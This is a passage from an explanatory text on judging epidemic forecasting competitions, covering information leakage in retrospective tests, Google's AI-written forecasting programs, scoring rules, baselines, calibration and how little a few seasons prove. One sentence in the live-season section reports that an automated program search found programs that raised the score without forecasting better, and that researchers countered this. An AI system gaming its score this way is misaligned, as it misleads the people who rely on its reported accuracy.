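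The choice of question can also give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If a researcher includes this question in a 2025 test because its answer is known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Seasonal targets mostly avoid it, because almost every season has a peak and a total. But choosing which epidemic to test can have a similar effect. Asking forecasters to predict weekly US deaths from a new coronavirus as of January 2020 reveals that the virus will reach the country.

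Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test event. A stricter rule is to use only events after the model's release, provided the developer hasn't changed the model's instructions or data since. Under that rule, a model released in September can be tested on the following winter, which returns the organiser to live forecasting. An organiser who accepts pre-trained models in a retrospective competition should at least ask teams for each model's name and release date.

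A live test doesn't show that a language model forecasts independently. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can match human forecasters by copying their published predictions. Epidemic hubs publish forecasts every week, so an entry that searches the internet may be repeating the hub's own ensemble forecast. Such an entry can be useful, but it adds little to an ensemble that already includes the same information.

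Another approach is to restrict the training data. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* describes models that forecast COVID-19 cases after training only on simulated epidemics and real data from other diseases, all available before 1 January 2020. Models trained on both kinds of data did better than models trained on either alone. The outcomes could not have leaked through the training data, but the researchers designed the study after the pandemic had begun. Hindsight may have influenced the decision to include information on coronavirus variants in the best model.

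### Google's retrospective test

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) that an AI system had written software that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC hub's ensemble. A language model writes a forecasting program, and a computer runs and scores it. A search procedure then picks a program for the language model to revise, sometimes returning to an earlier one when progress stalls. The scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

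The researchers tested the system on the 2024–25 season, using data as they stood on 1 May 2025. For each forecast period, it chose the program that had done best over the previous six weeks, which guarded against tuning on the test weeks. It then forecast admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Its average weighted interval score was 11% better than the ensemble's (25.9 against 29.1).

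The hub's teams had made their forecasts from early counts, but Google's system used the revised ones. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored possible differences in the data. Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and measured the effect in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available at the time was later revised. A relative score below 1 means Google's system did better than the ensemble.

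| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

The two were equal where the counts hardly changed, but Google's system appeared 31% better where they changed by more than a quarter. The nine largest revisions, out of 1,430 state-weeks, accounted for 20% of the total difference. The forecasts made for 28 December 2024, when holidays had delayed reports, accounted for 28%.

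Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. The 8% gain where counts changed by only 1–5% doesn't fully fit this explanation, and could be chance or a small real advantage. Still, the pattern is strong enough that the 11% isn't a credible measure of forecasting skill. Bracher and Funk also say that equalling an ensemble of expert teams would have been a good result. Organisers can use the same check on any retrospective entry. If its advantage is concentrated in the weeks with the largest revisions, it probably used data that live teams didn't have.

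The language model was another possible source of leakage. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, and Google released it in 2025, after the test season had begun, so it would not meet the strict release-date rule. Because it wrote software and did not make the forecasts directly, remembered outcomes were less likely to affect the results. The equal scores in weeks with little revision suggest that any effect was small, but they can't rule one out.

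Aygün and colleagues also reported that 14 of the at least 34 strategies they tried beat the ensemble, in a comparison covering only three forecast dates. With so many attempts and so few dates, some strategies would probably have won by luck. The 14 may also have benefited from the revised counts, although Bracher and Funk reanalysed only the main system.

### The live season

For the 2025–26 season, Google entered live forecasts of influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), so the system could not use revised counts or known outcomes. The live entry combined several different programs into an ensemble, whereas in the retrospective test the system had selected one program for each period. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble matched or beat CDC's hub ensembles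 for all three diseases. RSV was a harder test because there was little past data.

The researchers also had to stop the search from finding programs that raised the score without forecasting better. In retrospective experiments, they found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. A separate automated judge checked that programs meant to follow an epidemiological theory did so.

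According to Bracher and Funk, the entry topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. On 30 September, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that the entry had come first in CDC's influenza evaluation. CDC ranked its own ensemble seventh of 39 models in that evaluation.

The live result is much stronger evidence of skill than the retrospective one, but it doesn't confirm the earlier 11%. Bracher and Funk note that the method had changed substantially and that relative performance can vary widely over time. Google would have had to enter the original system to test the original claim.

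## Scoring the forecasts

Any ranking, including the one that put Google first in 2025–26, depends on the scoring rule. The rule determines whether teams gain by reporting what they believe, how much a single large error hurts a team's score and which places count most. FluSight has changed its rule several times. Reviewers judged the forecasts in the first season. CDC introduced the logarithmic score in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. CDC returned to the unmodified version for 2019–20 and has used the weighted interval score since FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions.

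### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to the correct bin. A probability of 50% scores −0.69, 10% scores −2.30 and 1% scores −4.61. Halving the probability lowers the score by 0.69.

A score is proper if a team can never improve its expected score by reporting something other than what it believes. To prove that the logarithmic score is proper, suppose a team believes the bins have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, but reports q₁, q₂ and so on.

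- The team's expected score is the sum of pᵢ ln qᵢ. An honest report would give the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ.
- The gain from misreporting is therefore the sum of pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).
- For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1. The gain is therefore at most the sum of pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1), which is the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, or 1 − 1 = 0.
- The two sides are equal only when x = 1, so any report that differs from the belief has a worse expected score.

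Some simple scoring rules reward teams for overstating their confidence. Suppose the score is the probability given to the correct answer, and a team believes an early peak has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but reporting 100% gives 0.70. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 70% gives a higher expected score (−0.61) than reporting 90% (−0.76).

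Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show how an improper score can mislead an organiser even when nobody is trying to exploit it. They simulated 10,000 forecasts of when a product would fail. Two of their five forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other's forecasts were too early and too narrow. The logarithmic score ranked the correct forecaster first, but the simple probability rule favoured the overconfident one, and the difference was statistically significant.

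Under a proper score, a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, but that forecast may not give it the best chance of winning. Suppose ten teams all believe that a peak before January has a 50% chance. Nine report 50%, and the tenth reports 90%. The tenth team's expected log score is −1.20, against −0.69 for the others, but it has a 50% chance of winning outright. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the incentive to misreport doesn't necessarily disappear as the number of scored events grows. An organiser can weaken this incentive by publishing every team's score and offering no prize for first place.

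### Comparing targets, and FluSight's skill

The null model in the dengue competition gave every bin equal probability, so it scored ln(1/52), or −3.95, on peak week and ln(1/11), or −2.40, on the other two targets. A score of −3.0 was therefore better than the null model's on peak week but worse on the season total. An average of raw scores across targets mostly reflects how many bins each target had.

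Subtracting the null model's score helps compare forecasts of different targets. Team N scored −2.96 on the Iquitos peak week, 0.99 better than the null model, so it typically gave the correct week 2.7 times as much probability as the null model did. Team B scored −2.03 on the Iquitos season total, 0.37 better, so it typically gave the correct outcome 1.4 times as much probability.

Comparing a forecast's score with the null model's adjusts for the number of bins but not for what is already known about the disease. Suppose a city's peaks always fall within the same 20 weeks. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over those weeks scores −3.00, which is 0.96 better than the null model, without any information about the coming season. Johansson and colleagues also compared the targets' entropy, a measure of how widely outcomes are spread, but it did not explain why teams scored better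 on some targets than on others.

FluSight exponentiated its mean logarithmic scores to make them easier to read, and CDC reported the result as forecast skill. Skill runs from 0 to 1 and equals the geometric mean of the probabilities a team gave to the correct answers. One bad miss lowers it sharply, so a team that gave the correct answers 50%, 50% and 2% has a skill of 0.17, while the ordinary average of those probabilities is 0.34. Skill is not comparable between targets, since a null model would have a skill of 0.02 with 52 bins and 0.09 with 11.

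*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* also describes the gap between two teams' log scores in terms of betting. Suppose Team B sets the odds from its forecasts, and Team A divides its money among the bins in proportion to its own probabilities. Each round multiplies Team A's money by the probability Team A gave the correct bin, divided by the probability Team B gave it. If Team A's log score averages −1.6 and Team B's averages −2.0, Team A's money typically grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round.

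### What a zero costs

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that gives zero probability to what then happens scores minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays at minus infinity however good later forecasts are. The dengue competition's organisers raised such zeros to 0.001, but each one still scored −6.91.

The dengue ranking normally used 28 early-season forecasts for each target in each city, from seven forecast dates in each of four seasons. On an 11-bin target, a forecast that gives the correct bin zero probability scores 4.51 below the null model, which lowers the team's average by 4.51/28 = 0.16. To match the null model, the team would have to give the correct bin about 18% more probability than the null model does in each of the other 27 forecasts. The top two teams on San Juan's season total were 0.006 apart, so a single zero could easily decide a ranking.

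FluSight set a minimum log score of −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.005%. A single score of −10 among 28 forecasts on an 11-bin target would lower a model's average score by 0.27 relative to the null model.

A minimum score also makes the rule improper, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out. Suppose a team forecasting under the dengue rule believed that a bin had a 0.05% chance. If the outcome fell in that bin, the team would score −7.60 for reporting 0.05% but −6.91 for reporting zero, and reporting zero would also let it give the 0.05% to another bin. The gain is tiny, but the rule rewards a team for giving a possible outcome zero probability.

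An organiser can avoid this by requiring a probability of at least 0.1% in every bin and returning any file that breaks the rule. The logarithmic score then needs no adjustment. With 52 bins, a team can give at most 94.9% to any one bin, so the best possible score falls only from 0 to −0.05.

Teams can also protect themselves against very low scores by submitting a mixture of 95% their own forecast and 5% the null model. This lowers the score on any forecast by at most about 0.05, and the score on an 11-bin target can never fall below −5.39. Many of the dengue teams that gave zero probability to outcomes that occurred would probably have scored better with such a mixture.

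### Credit for near misses

The ordinary logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. If two teams each give 10% to week 9, when the peak occurs, they get the same score even if one puts its remaining 90% on weeks 8 and 10 and the other puts it on week 30.

From 2015–16, FluSight also counted the probability in neighbouring bins. In CDC's example, a team forecasting the start of the season gives 20% to week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the score is ln(0.6) = −0.51 instead of ln(0.3) = −1.20. By 2016–17, when the bins for influenza-like illness were a tenth of a percentage point wide, CDC counted five bins on either side of the correct one. Statisticians call this the multibin logarithmic score.

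CDC wanted to reduce the effect of data revisions, which could move the outcome into the next bin after a team had submitted a good forecast. The researchers who used the score also argued that it measured accuracy that mattered in practice. An official probably would not act differently if visits reached 3.5% instead of 3.4%.

Bracher (2019) proved in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* that the score is improper. Suppose the score counts the probability assigned to the correct week and to the week on either side of it, and a team believes the peak has a 30% chance of falling in week 3, 40% in week 4 and 30% in week 5. If the team reports these probabilities, it scores ln(0.7) when the peak comes in week 3 or 5 and ln(1) = 0 when it comes in week 4, so its expected score is 0.6 × ln(0.7) = −0.21. If it instead assigns 100% to week 4, it scores 0 whichever of the three weeks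 is correct.

A forecast can be blurred by replacing each bin's probability with the average of its own and its neighbours' probabilities. The multibin score of any forecast equals the ordinary logarithmic score of its blurred version plus a constant, which is ln 3 when the rule credits one neighbour on each side. Because the ordinary score is proper, a team expects its best score when the blurred version of its forecast matches its belief, so it has an incentive to submit a forecast narrower than that belief.

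The best submission can look quite unlike the belief. Bracher calculated these two cases, again with one neighbour credited on each side:

| | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | −0.64 |
| Best submission | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | −0.46 |
| Belief | 60% | 20% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% | −0.42 |
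| Best submission | 0% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% | −0.26 |

In the upper case, the team does best by giving no probability to the week it considers most likely. In the lower case, it does best by claiming to be almost sure of week 3, although it believes that week 2 is three times as likely.

Bracher then adjusted real forecasts in this way, using Los Alamos National Laboratory's forecasts for the whole US in 2016–17. The laboratory's model had done well over several seasons. The adjusted forecasts scored better on all seven targets. Scores improved the most for one-week-ahead forecasts, from −0.30 to −0.19, which raises the skill from 0.74 to 0.83. They improved the least for peak height, from −0.62 to −0.59. The adjusted one-week-ahead forecasts had spikes with gaps between them, which Bracher thought unlikely to help health officials. The size of the gain may not be typical because this was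 one model in one season, but the proof does not depend on that size.

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had exploited the rule on purpose. The greater danger is that teams will do so by accident. Teams often choose a model's settings by testing which would have scored best in past seasons. If they use the multibin score for this, they will tend to pick settings that make the model overconfident.

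#### The reply and the change of rule

In their seven-season comparison of influenza models, Reich and colleagues had already acknowledged that the score was improper. Their reply to Bracher, which two CDC scientists co-wrote, discussed how useful different scoring rules are for public health. They had a reasonable point that the probability of landing within half a percentage point is easier to explain than the probability of one narrow bin. But an organiser can publish that probability without ranking teams by it, and Bracher recommended doing so while using a proper score for the evaluation. The argument about revisions is weaker, because if the final data decide the outcome, a proper score already rewards teams that allow for revisions in their forecasts.

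CDC stopped giving credit for neighbouring bins from the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the new rule as the logarithm of the probability in the single correct bin, still with a minimum of −10. Because of that minimum, the new rule was not strictly proper either, but the minimum matters only for outcomes a team considers almost impossible.

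Bracher listed a dozen studies that used the multibin score. They include CDC's evaluation of the 2015–16 season and Reich and colleagues' comparison, so the skill figures in both include probability that teams gave to neighbouring bins. These figures are higher than ordinary scores would be, and the rankings may slightly favour models with overconfident forecasts.

The logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends just on the probability given to the correct bin, a result that *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) traces to Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Organisers who want a proper score that credits near misses therefore need one that also uses the probabilities given to other bins.

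### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, is proper and takes into account the distance between the forecast and the observed value. It also suits forecasts given as quantiles, which don't state a probability for each possible count. WIS is always finite. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) write that the logarithmic score's severe penalties give an occasional misguided forecast too much influence.

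The calculation starts with a score for each interval. A 50% interval should miss the outcome half the time, and a 95% interval should miss it 5% of the time. If α is the share of outcomes an interval should miss, its score is

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome.

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For a forecast with a median m, K intervals and an outcome y,

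WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × score) over the K intervals] ÷ (K + ½).

Suppose a forecast of weekly admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 180, and the outcome is 200.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 50% interval | 40 + 4 × 80 = 360 | 0.25 | 90 |
| 95% interval | 130 + 40 × 20 = 930 | 0.025 | 23.25 |
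| Sum | | | 163.25 |

With two intervals, the divisor is 2.5, so the WIS is 163.25/2.5 = 65.3. The widths of the intervals account for 5.3 of this, and the other 60 comes from forecasting too few admissions. If the outcome had been 110, inside both intervals, the WIS would have been 7.3.

The penalty of 2/α gives a team its best expected score when it reports the interval it believes. For the upper end of a 50% interval, 2/α is 4. Raising that end by one admission always adds 1 to the score for width, and takes 4 off the penalty if the outcome lies above it. The change improves the expected score as long as the team sees more than a 25% chance of an outcome above the upper end. The best upper end is therefore the value the team expects the outcome to exceed 25% of the time, which is the correct upper end for a 50% interval. By the same reasoning, the best upper end for a 95% interval is the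 value with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded.

If a forecast consists only of a median, the WIS is the size of the error. A team that put every quantile at 100 would score 100 if there were 200 admissions, compared with 65.3 for the team that expressed some uncertainty. The logarithmic score would give the same forecast an infinite penalty. WIS is therefore less vulnerable to one disastrous forecast, but it also punishes extreme overconfidence much less.

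The 23 quantiles that FluSight and the COVID-19 hub collected form a median and 11 prediction intervals. For its admissions targets, CDC rounded the lower quantiles down and the upper ones up before scoring, so that no team's interval missed the observed count by a fraction of a patient. Organisers should check their code against a case worked by hand, since published examples can contain errors. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which describes the weighted interval score, originally gave two example values as 103.9 and 87.8. A 2022 correction by Bracher, Ray and colleagues changed them to 105.3 and 88.9.

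### Large places and large epidemics

WIS is measured in the same units as the target. If every number in the worked example were ten times larger, the WIS would be 653 instead of 65.3, though the forecast would be no worse in relative terms. The average WIS across a state with thousands of weekly admissions and a state with a few dozen therefore depends almost entirely on the larger state. For this reason, CDC left the national forecasts out of its main averages for 2021–22 and 2022–23.

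Average WIS also depends on how many admissions a season has. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the ensemble's average WIS rose from 13.86 in the earlier season to 51.72 in the later one, while the baseline's rose by even more, from 16.99 to 67.69. The later season had far more admissions, so the ensemble's higher score does not mean that its forecasts had become nearly four times worse.

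Bosse and colleagues propose taking the natural logarithm of the forecasts and the outcome before calculating the WIS. CDC tried this, first adding one to every count because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Without that adjustment, the worked example scores 0.44, even when every number is ten times larger. The score remains proper because taking logarithms keeps the quantiles in the same order.

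Bosse (2024) describes the score on the logarithmic scale as a probabilistic version of the relative error that also measures how well a team forecast the epidemic's growth rate. If admissions are 100 this week and a team forecasts 100 for next week, it is forecasting a growth rate of zero. If admissions then rise to 200, the growth rate is ln 2 = 0.69, and the error on the logarithmic scale is also 0.69. An epidemic tends to grow by multiplication, so missing a doubling is a similar mistake in a small state and a large one.

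CDC's reanalysis found no notable differences in performance on the logarithmic scale. This is true of the leading models, as the same five came top on both scales within each season. But in 2022–23 CovidSP, a Johns Hopkins model, ranked last of 18 on the ordinary scale, with an average WIS 88% worse than the baseline's after adjustment for missing forecasts. On the logarithmic scale it ranked sixth and was 18% better than the baseline. It probably made a few very large errors where counts were high and was reasonable elsewhere.

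The logarithmic scale has its own bias, because it gives a lot of weight to very small counts. With one added to each count, a forecast of two admissions when there are five is off by ln(6/3) = 0.69, about the same error as forecasting 1,000 when there are 2,000. The second error would matter far more to hospitals. Organisers should report scores on both scales and say in advance which one will decide the ranking. The ordinary scale is probably better for national bed planning, and the logarithmic scale is probably better for comparing methods across states.

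CDC also ranked the models separately for each place, week and forecast horizon, then rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so Vermont counts as much as Texas. In both seasons, the FluSight ensemble ranked in the top half almost 80% of the time, while several other models ranked in either the best or the worst quarter most of the time. Ranks are good for judging consistency, but they don't show whether a model lost by one admission or by a thousand.

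### Choosing a baseline

Relative WIS compares a team's score with a baseline model's. If both have made every forecast, it is the team's average WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the team did better. In 2021–22, a Carnegie Mellon model had an average WIS of 12.54 and the baseline 16.99, for a relative WIS of 0.74.

Absolute scores can be misleading without a baseline for comparison. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* points out that a forecaster can get a reasonably good weighted interval score (WIS) by repeating past values, because sudden changes may be rare over short periods. Such a forecast tells officials little they don't already know.

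FluSight's baseline uses the latest weekly count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks. To set the intervals, CDC takes all the past week-to-week changes in a location, counts each one as both a rise and a fall, and smooths the resulting distribution. It also keeps the forecasts from going below zero.

In 2015–16, FluSight used a different baseline, a forecast based on influenza-like illness in the same week of earlier seasons. Its skill was about 0.40 at every distance from one to four weeks ahead, since it never used the current season's data. Nine of the 14 entries beat it one week ahead, but only three did four weeks ahead. By contrast, a baseline that repeats the latest count is hard to beat one week ahead, when little has changed, but should become easier to beat at longer distances if the epidemic is growing or shrinking.

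The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between seasons. Counting the ensemble, six of 23 models beat FluSight's baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Models may have improved with more admissions data, but admissions also rose and fell very quickly in 2022–23, so a baseline that repeats last week's count would have been badly wrong. The scores can't show how much each explanation contributed. Organisers can reduce the problem by using two baselines, one that repeats the latest count and one based on past seasons, and checking whether a model beats both.

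### Calibration and coverage

Organisers usually check the calibration of quantile forecasts by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Coverage can't replace a score, because a forecaster could give an interval from zero to a million admissions 19 times out of 20 and a very narrow one the other time, and its 95% intervals would have almost perfect coverage. In 2021–22, FluSight's baseline had nearly perfect coverage for its 50% intervals, at 49%, but six models still had a better WIS.

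A good WIS doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The model with the best relative WIS in 2022–23, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had 95% intervals that contained only 78% of outcomes. One reason is that WIS gives little weight to the widest intervals. In the worked example, the outcome fell outside the 95% interval, which should happen once in 20 times, but that miss added only 8 of the 65.3 points. Someone who uses the upper end of the 95% interval as a near-worst case therefore needs to see the interval's coverage as well as the model's ranking.

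Averages can also hide weeks when calibration fails. In 2022–23, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained 86% of outcomes over the season, but only 29%, or about 15 of the 52 states and territories, in one November week when admissions were rising fast. Influenza often rises in many states at once, so the intervals missed in many states in the same week. CDC saw the same pattern in 2025–26, when the ensemble's national 95% intervals missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Organisers should therefore plot coverage week by week.

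### Teams that skip weeks

Teams miss deadlines, join late or forecast only some places. If an organiser simply averages the forecasts each team submitted, a team can look good by skipping the hard weeks. Suppose a baseline and two teams have these WIS values in a quiet week and a peak week:

| | Quiet week | Peak week | Simple average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.0 |
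| Team A | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Team B | 9 | No forecast | 9 | 0.9 |

Team B has by far the best average, but it did worse than Team A in the only week they both forecast. Pairwise comparison corrects this in three steps:

1. For each pair of models, the organiser takes the forecasts that both submitted and divides one model's average WIS by the other's. Team A's ratio to the baseline is 88/110 = 0.8. Team B's is 9/10 = 0.9 against the baseline and 9/8 = 1.125 against Team A.
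2. Each model's ratios, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, are combined into a geometric mean. This gives 0.893 for Team A, 1.004 for Team B and 1.116 for the baseline.
3. Dividing by the baseline's figure gives the relative WIS, 0.8 for Team A and 0.9 for Team B.

The correction changed how the InfluPaint model compared with the baseline in FluSight's 2022–23 season. InfluPaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts, and its average WIS of 61.14 was about 10% better than the baseline's 67.69. But its relative WIS was 1.05, so on a fair comparison it was slightly worse than the baseline. The forecasts it skipped must have been harder than average.

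Pairwise comparison assumes that a team would have done about as well, relative to the others, in the weeks it skipped. If Team B's model would have scored 200 in the peak week, its relative WIS over both weeks would have been 1.9. Neither number can be calculated from the submitted forecasts, so CDC also limits the evaluation to models that submitted at least 75% of the requested forecasts. In 2025–26, 39 of 53 models qualified.

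The 75% rule limits the problem but does not remove it, because a team can still miss seven weeks of a 30-week season, enough to avoid most of a sharp rise. The rule also excludes useful evidence. From October 2022 to January 2023, when admissions climbed and peaked, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. That model, which was based on human judgement, was left out of the main evaluation because it had too few forecasts over the full season. Organisers could publish such results separately, for the weeks a model covered.

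FluSight's older rule gave each missing forecast a score of −10. This left teams no reason to skip a hard week, but the penalty could outweigh the scores of the forecasts they did submit. In 2015–16, one entry started in week 4 and so missed 14 of the 20 weeks that counted for the national onset. Perfect forecasts in the other six would have given it an average of −7, a skill of 0.0009. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports its skill as 0.001, a figure that readers can use to learn almost nothing about the model. The paper also reports a skill of 0.105 for an entry that missed the first seven weeks, although the rule would have capped it at 0.03, so CDC either did not apply the penalty to that entry or recorded its starting week wrongly.

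The German-Polish organisers used a less extreme rule, giving a missing forecast the worst score any other team received for that target. The penalty depends on how hard the week was, so missing the peak is penalised much more than missing a quiet week. But one very poor model can make the penalty much harsher for other teams that miss a forecast, and late entrants are still penalised for weeks before they joined. For a competition that new teams can join at any time, pairwise comparison with a participation threshold is probably better. A fixed penalty makes more sense when every team has agreed to forecast every week from the start.

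## How much a ranking on a few seasons can prove

Even with a fair score, the ranking of teams may change with another season. In the dengue competition, Team J beat Team G on San Juan's season total by 0.006 over four test seasons. Whether such a lead is meaningful depends on how much the gap between two teams varies from season to season and how many independent seasons it covers.

### Counting the independent evidence

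Each dengue team made 312 test forecasts, covering three targets on 13 dates in four seasons and two cities, but these concern only eight location-seasons. A method that leans towards early peaks gains on most of its 13 peak-week forecasts for a season when the peak comes early and loses on most of them when it comes late. The targets overlap too, since a season with a high peak usually has a high total. Even the eight location-seasons may not be independent, because El Niño can change the weather in San Juan and Iquitos in the same year, and a dengue virus type spreading through the Americas can reach both.

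A standard formula shows how much the overlap costs. Suppose n scores come in groups of m, and any two scores in a group have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent scores. The reason is that the variance of an average of m unrelated scores is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one score, and the shared part of the scores multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r.

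For one target in one city, a dengue team made 52 test forecasts, 13 in each of four seasons. If r, the correlation within a season, is 0.8, they are equivalent to 52/(1 + 12 × 0.8) = 52/10.6, or about five independent forecasts. Weekly forecasts would have given 208 per team, equivalent to 208/41.8, which is still about five. With four seasons and an r of 0.8, the effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 4/0.8 = 5, however often the teams forecast.

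The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and four seasons are too few to estimate it well. At 0.5, the 52 forecasts would be worth about seven independent ones. When an organiser compares two teams, the relevant correlation is between the gaps in their scores. It may be lower than the correlation between the scores, because a hard season worsens both teams' scores. The safest approach is to average each team's scores within a season and treat the four seasonal averages as the data, which avoids estimating the correlation.

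### What four seasons can establish

Suppose method A beats method B in all four test seasons. If the methods were equally good, each season would be a coin toss, and one of them would win all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the two-sided p-value of a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Five straight wins give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a method needs to win six seasons out of six, or eight out of nine if it loses once.

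A t-test also uses the size of each win. Take these invented average logarithmic scores, where closer to zero is better:

| | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Season 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.8 | −1.93 |
| Method B | −2.1 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −2.33 |
| A minus B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Method A typically gave the correct outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as method B. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.26, so the standard error of their average is 0.26/√4 = 0.13. With only four values, the average has to be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant, or about 1.6 standard deviations. Method A's lead is 3.10 standard errors, slightly below that threshold. The 95% interval for its true advantage runs from −0.01 to 0.81, so the data are consistent both with no advantage and with method A giving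 the correct outcome more than twice as much probability as method B.

Real differences between good methods are probably smaller than that compared with the variation between seasons. The table shows how a t-test would do if one method were truly better by half a standard deviation:

| Seasons | Average gap needed for significance, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting a true gap of half a standard deviation |
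|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.59 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 56% |
| 34 | 0.35 | 81% |

The usual planning formula gives a similar answer. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.5² = 31 seasons, where 1.96 is the large-sample significance threshold and 0.84 corresponds to the 80%. The exact figure for a t-test is 34. FluSight has completed 12 seasons since 2013, during which it has changed its targets and most teams have changed their methods.

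A health department that has to pick one method now can still reasonably pick the leader, because four wins out of four make A a better bet than B. But the organiser should not claim to have shown that A is better, and nobody should discard B on this evidence.

### Luck and the winner's lead

Luck matters so much because small errors in a probability worsen the average score only slightly. MacKay (2025) works this out in *Who has the best probabilities?* for the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who says 50% always scores 0.25. One who says 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, an average of 0.26. The error adds 0.01 per question on average, while luck moves the score by 0.10 either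 way. After 100 such questions, the less accurate forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400 about a 2% chance.

MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, applied the same reasoning to the department's football World Cup tournament, where colleagues gave probabilities for 64 matches. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner who leads by more than 0.02 is almost certainly the best forecaster. MacKay won the 2010 tournament by 0.002 and attributes the win to probable luck. The rankings of the top 15 to 20 players were accurate only to within three to five places either way. A dengue competition with eight peak weeks has far fewer outcomes to score than a tournament with 64 matches.

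The winner's lead is also larger, on average, than its real advantage, because the winner is the team with the best combination of skill and luck. If 16 equally good teams had independent luck, the best would score about 1.8 standard errors above the average team. If the standard error of a four-season average were 0.3, the winner would appear 0.53 ahead, as if it had given the correct outcomes 1.7 times as much probability, despite having no real advantage. Teams that use the same counts share much of their luck, so the apparent lead would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it would be about 0.37.

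When teams differ in skill, part of the winner's lead comes from skill. If skill and luck contribute about equally to the variation in teams' scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average team should remain in the next season.

The team with the best training score on a target also had the best test score on it in only one of the six dengue contests. If all 16 teams had been equally good and the contests independent, the chance of at least one such repeat would have been 32%, so the single repeat is almost no evidence of which team was best. The teams were certainly not equally good, since some scored far below the null model, but the scores distinguish bad teams from reasonable ones much better than they distinguish the best team from the second best.

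#### A tournament that the best forecasters never win

With many contestants, luck can put a less accurate forecaster first. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who each gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no events. Their typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. For example, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points won 78% of the time against one with a typical error of 15. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300, and the very best contestants never won.

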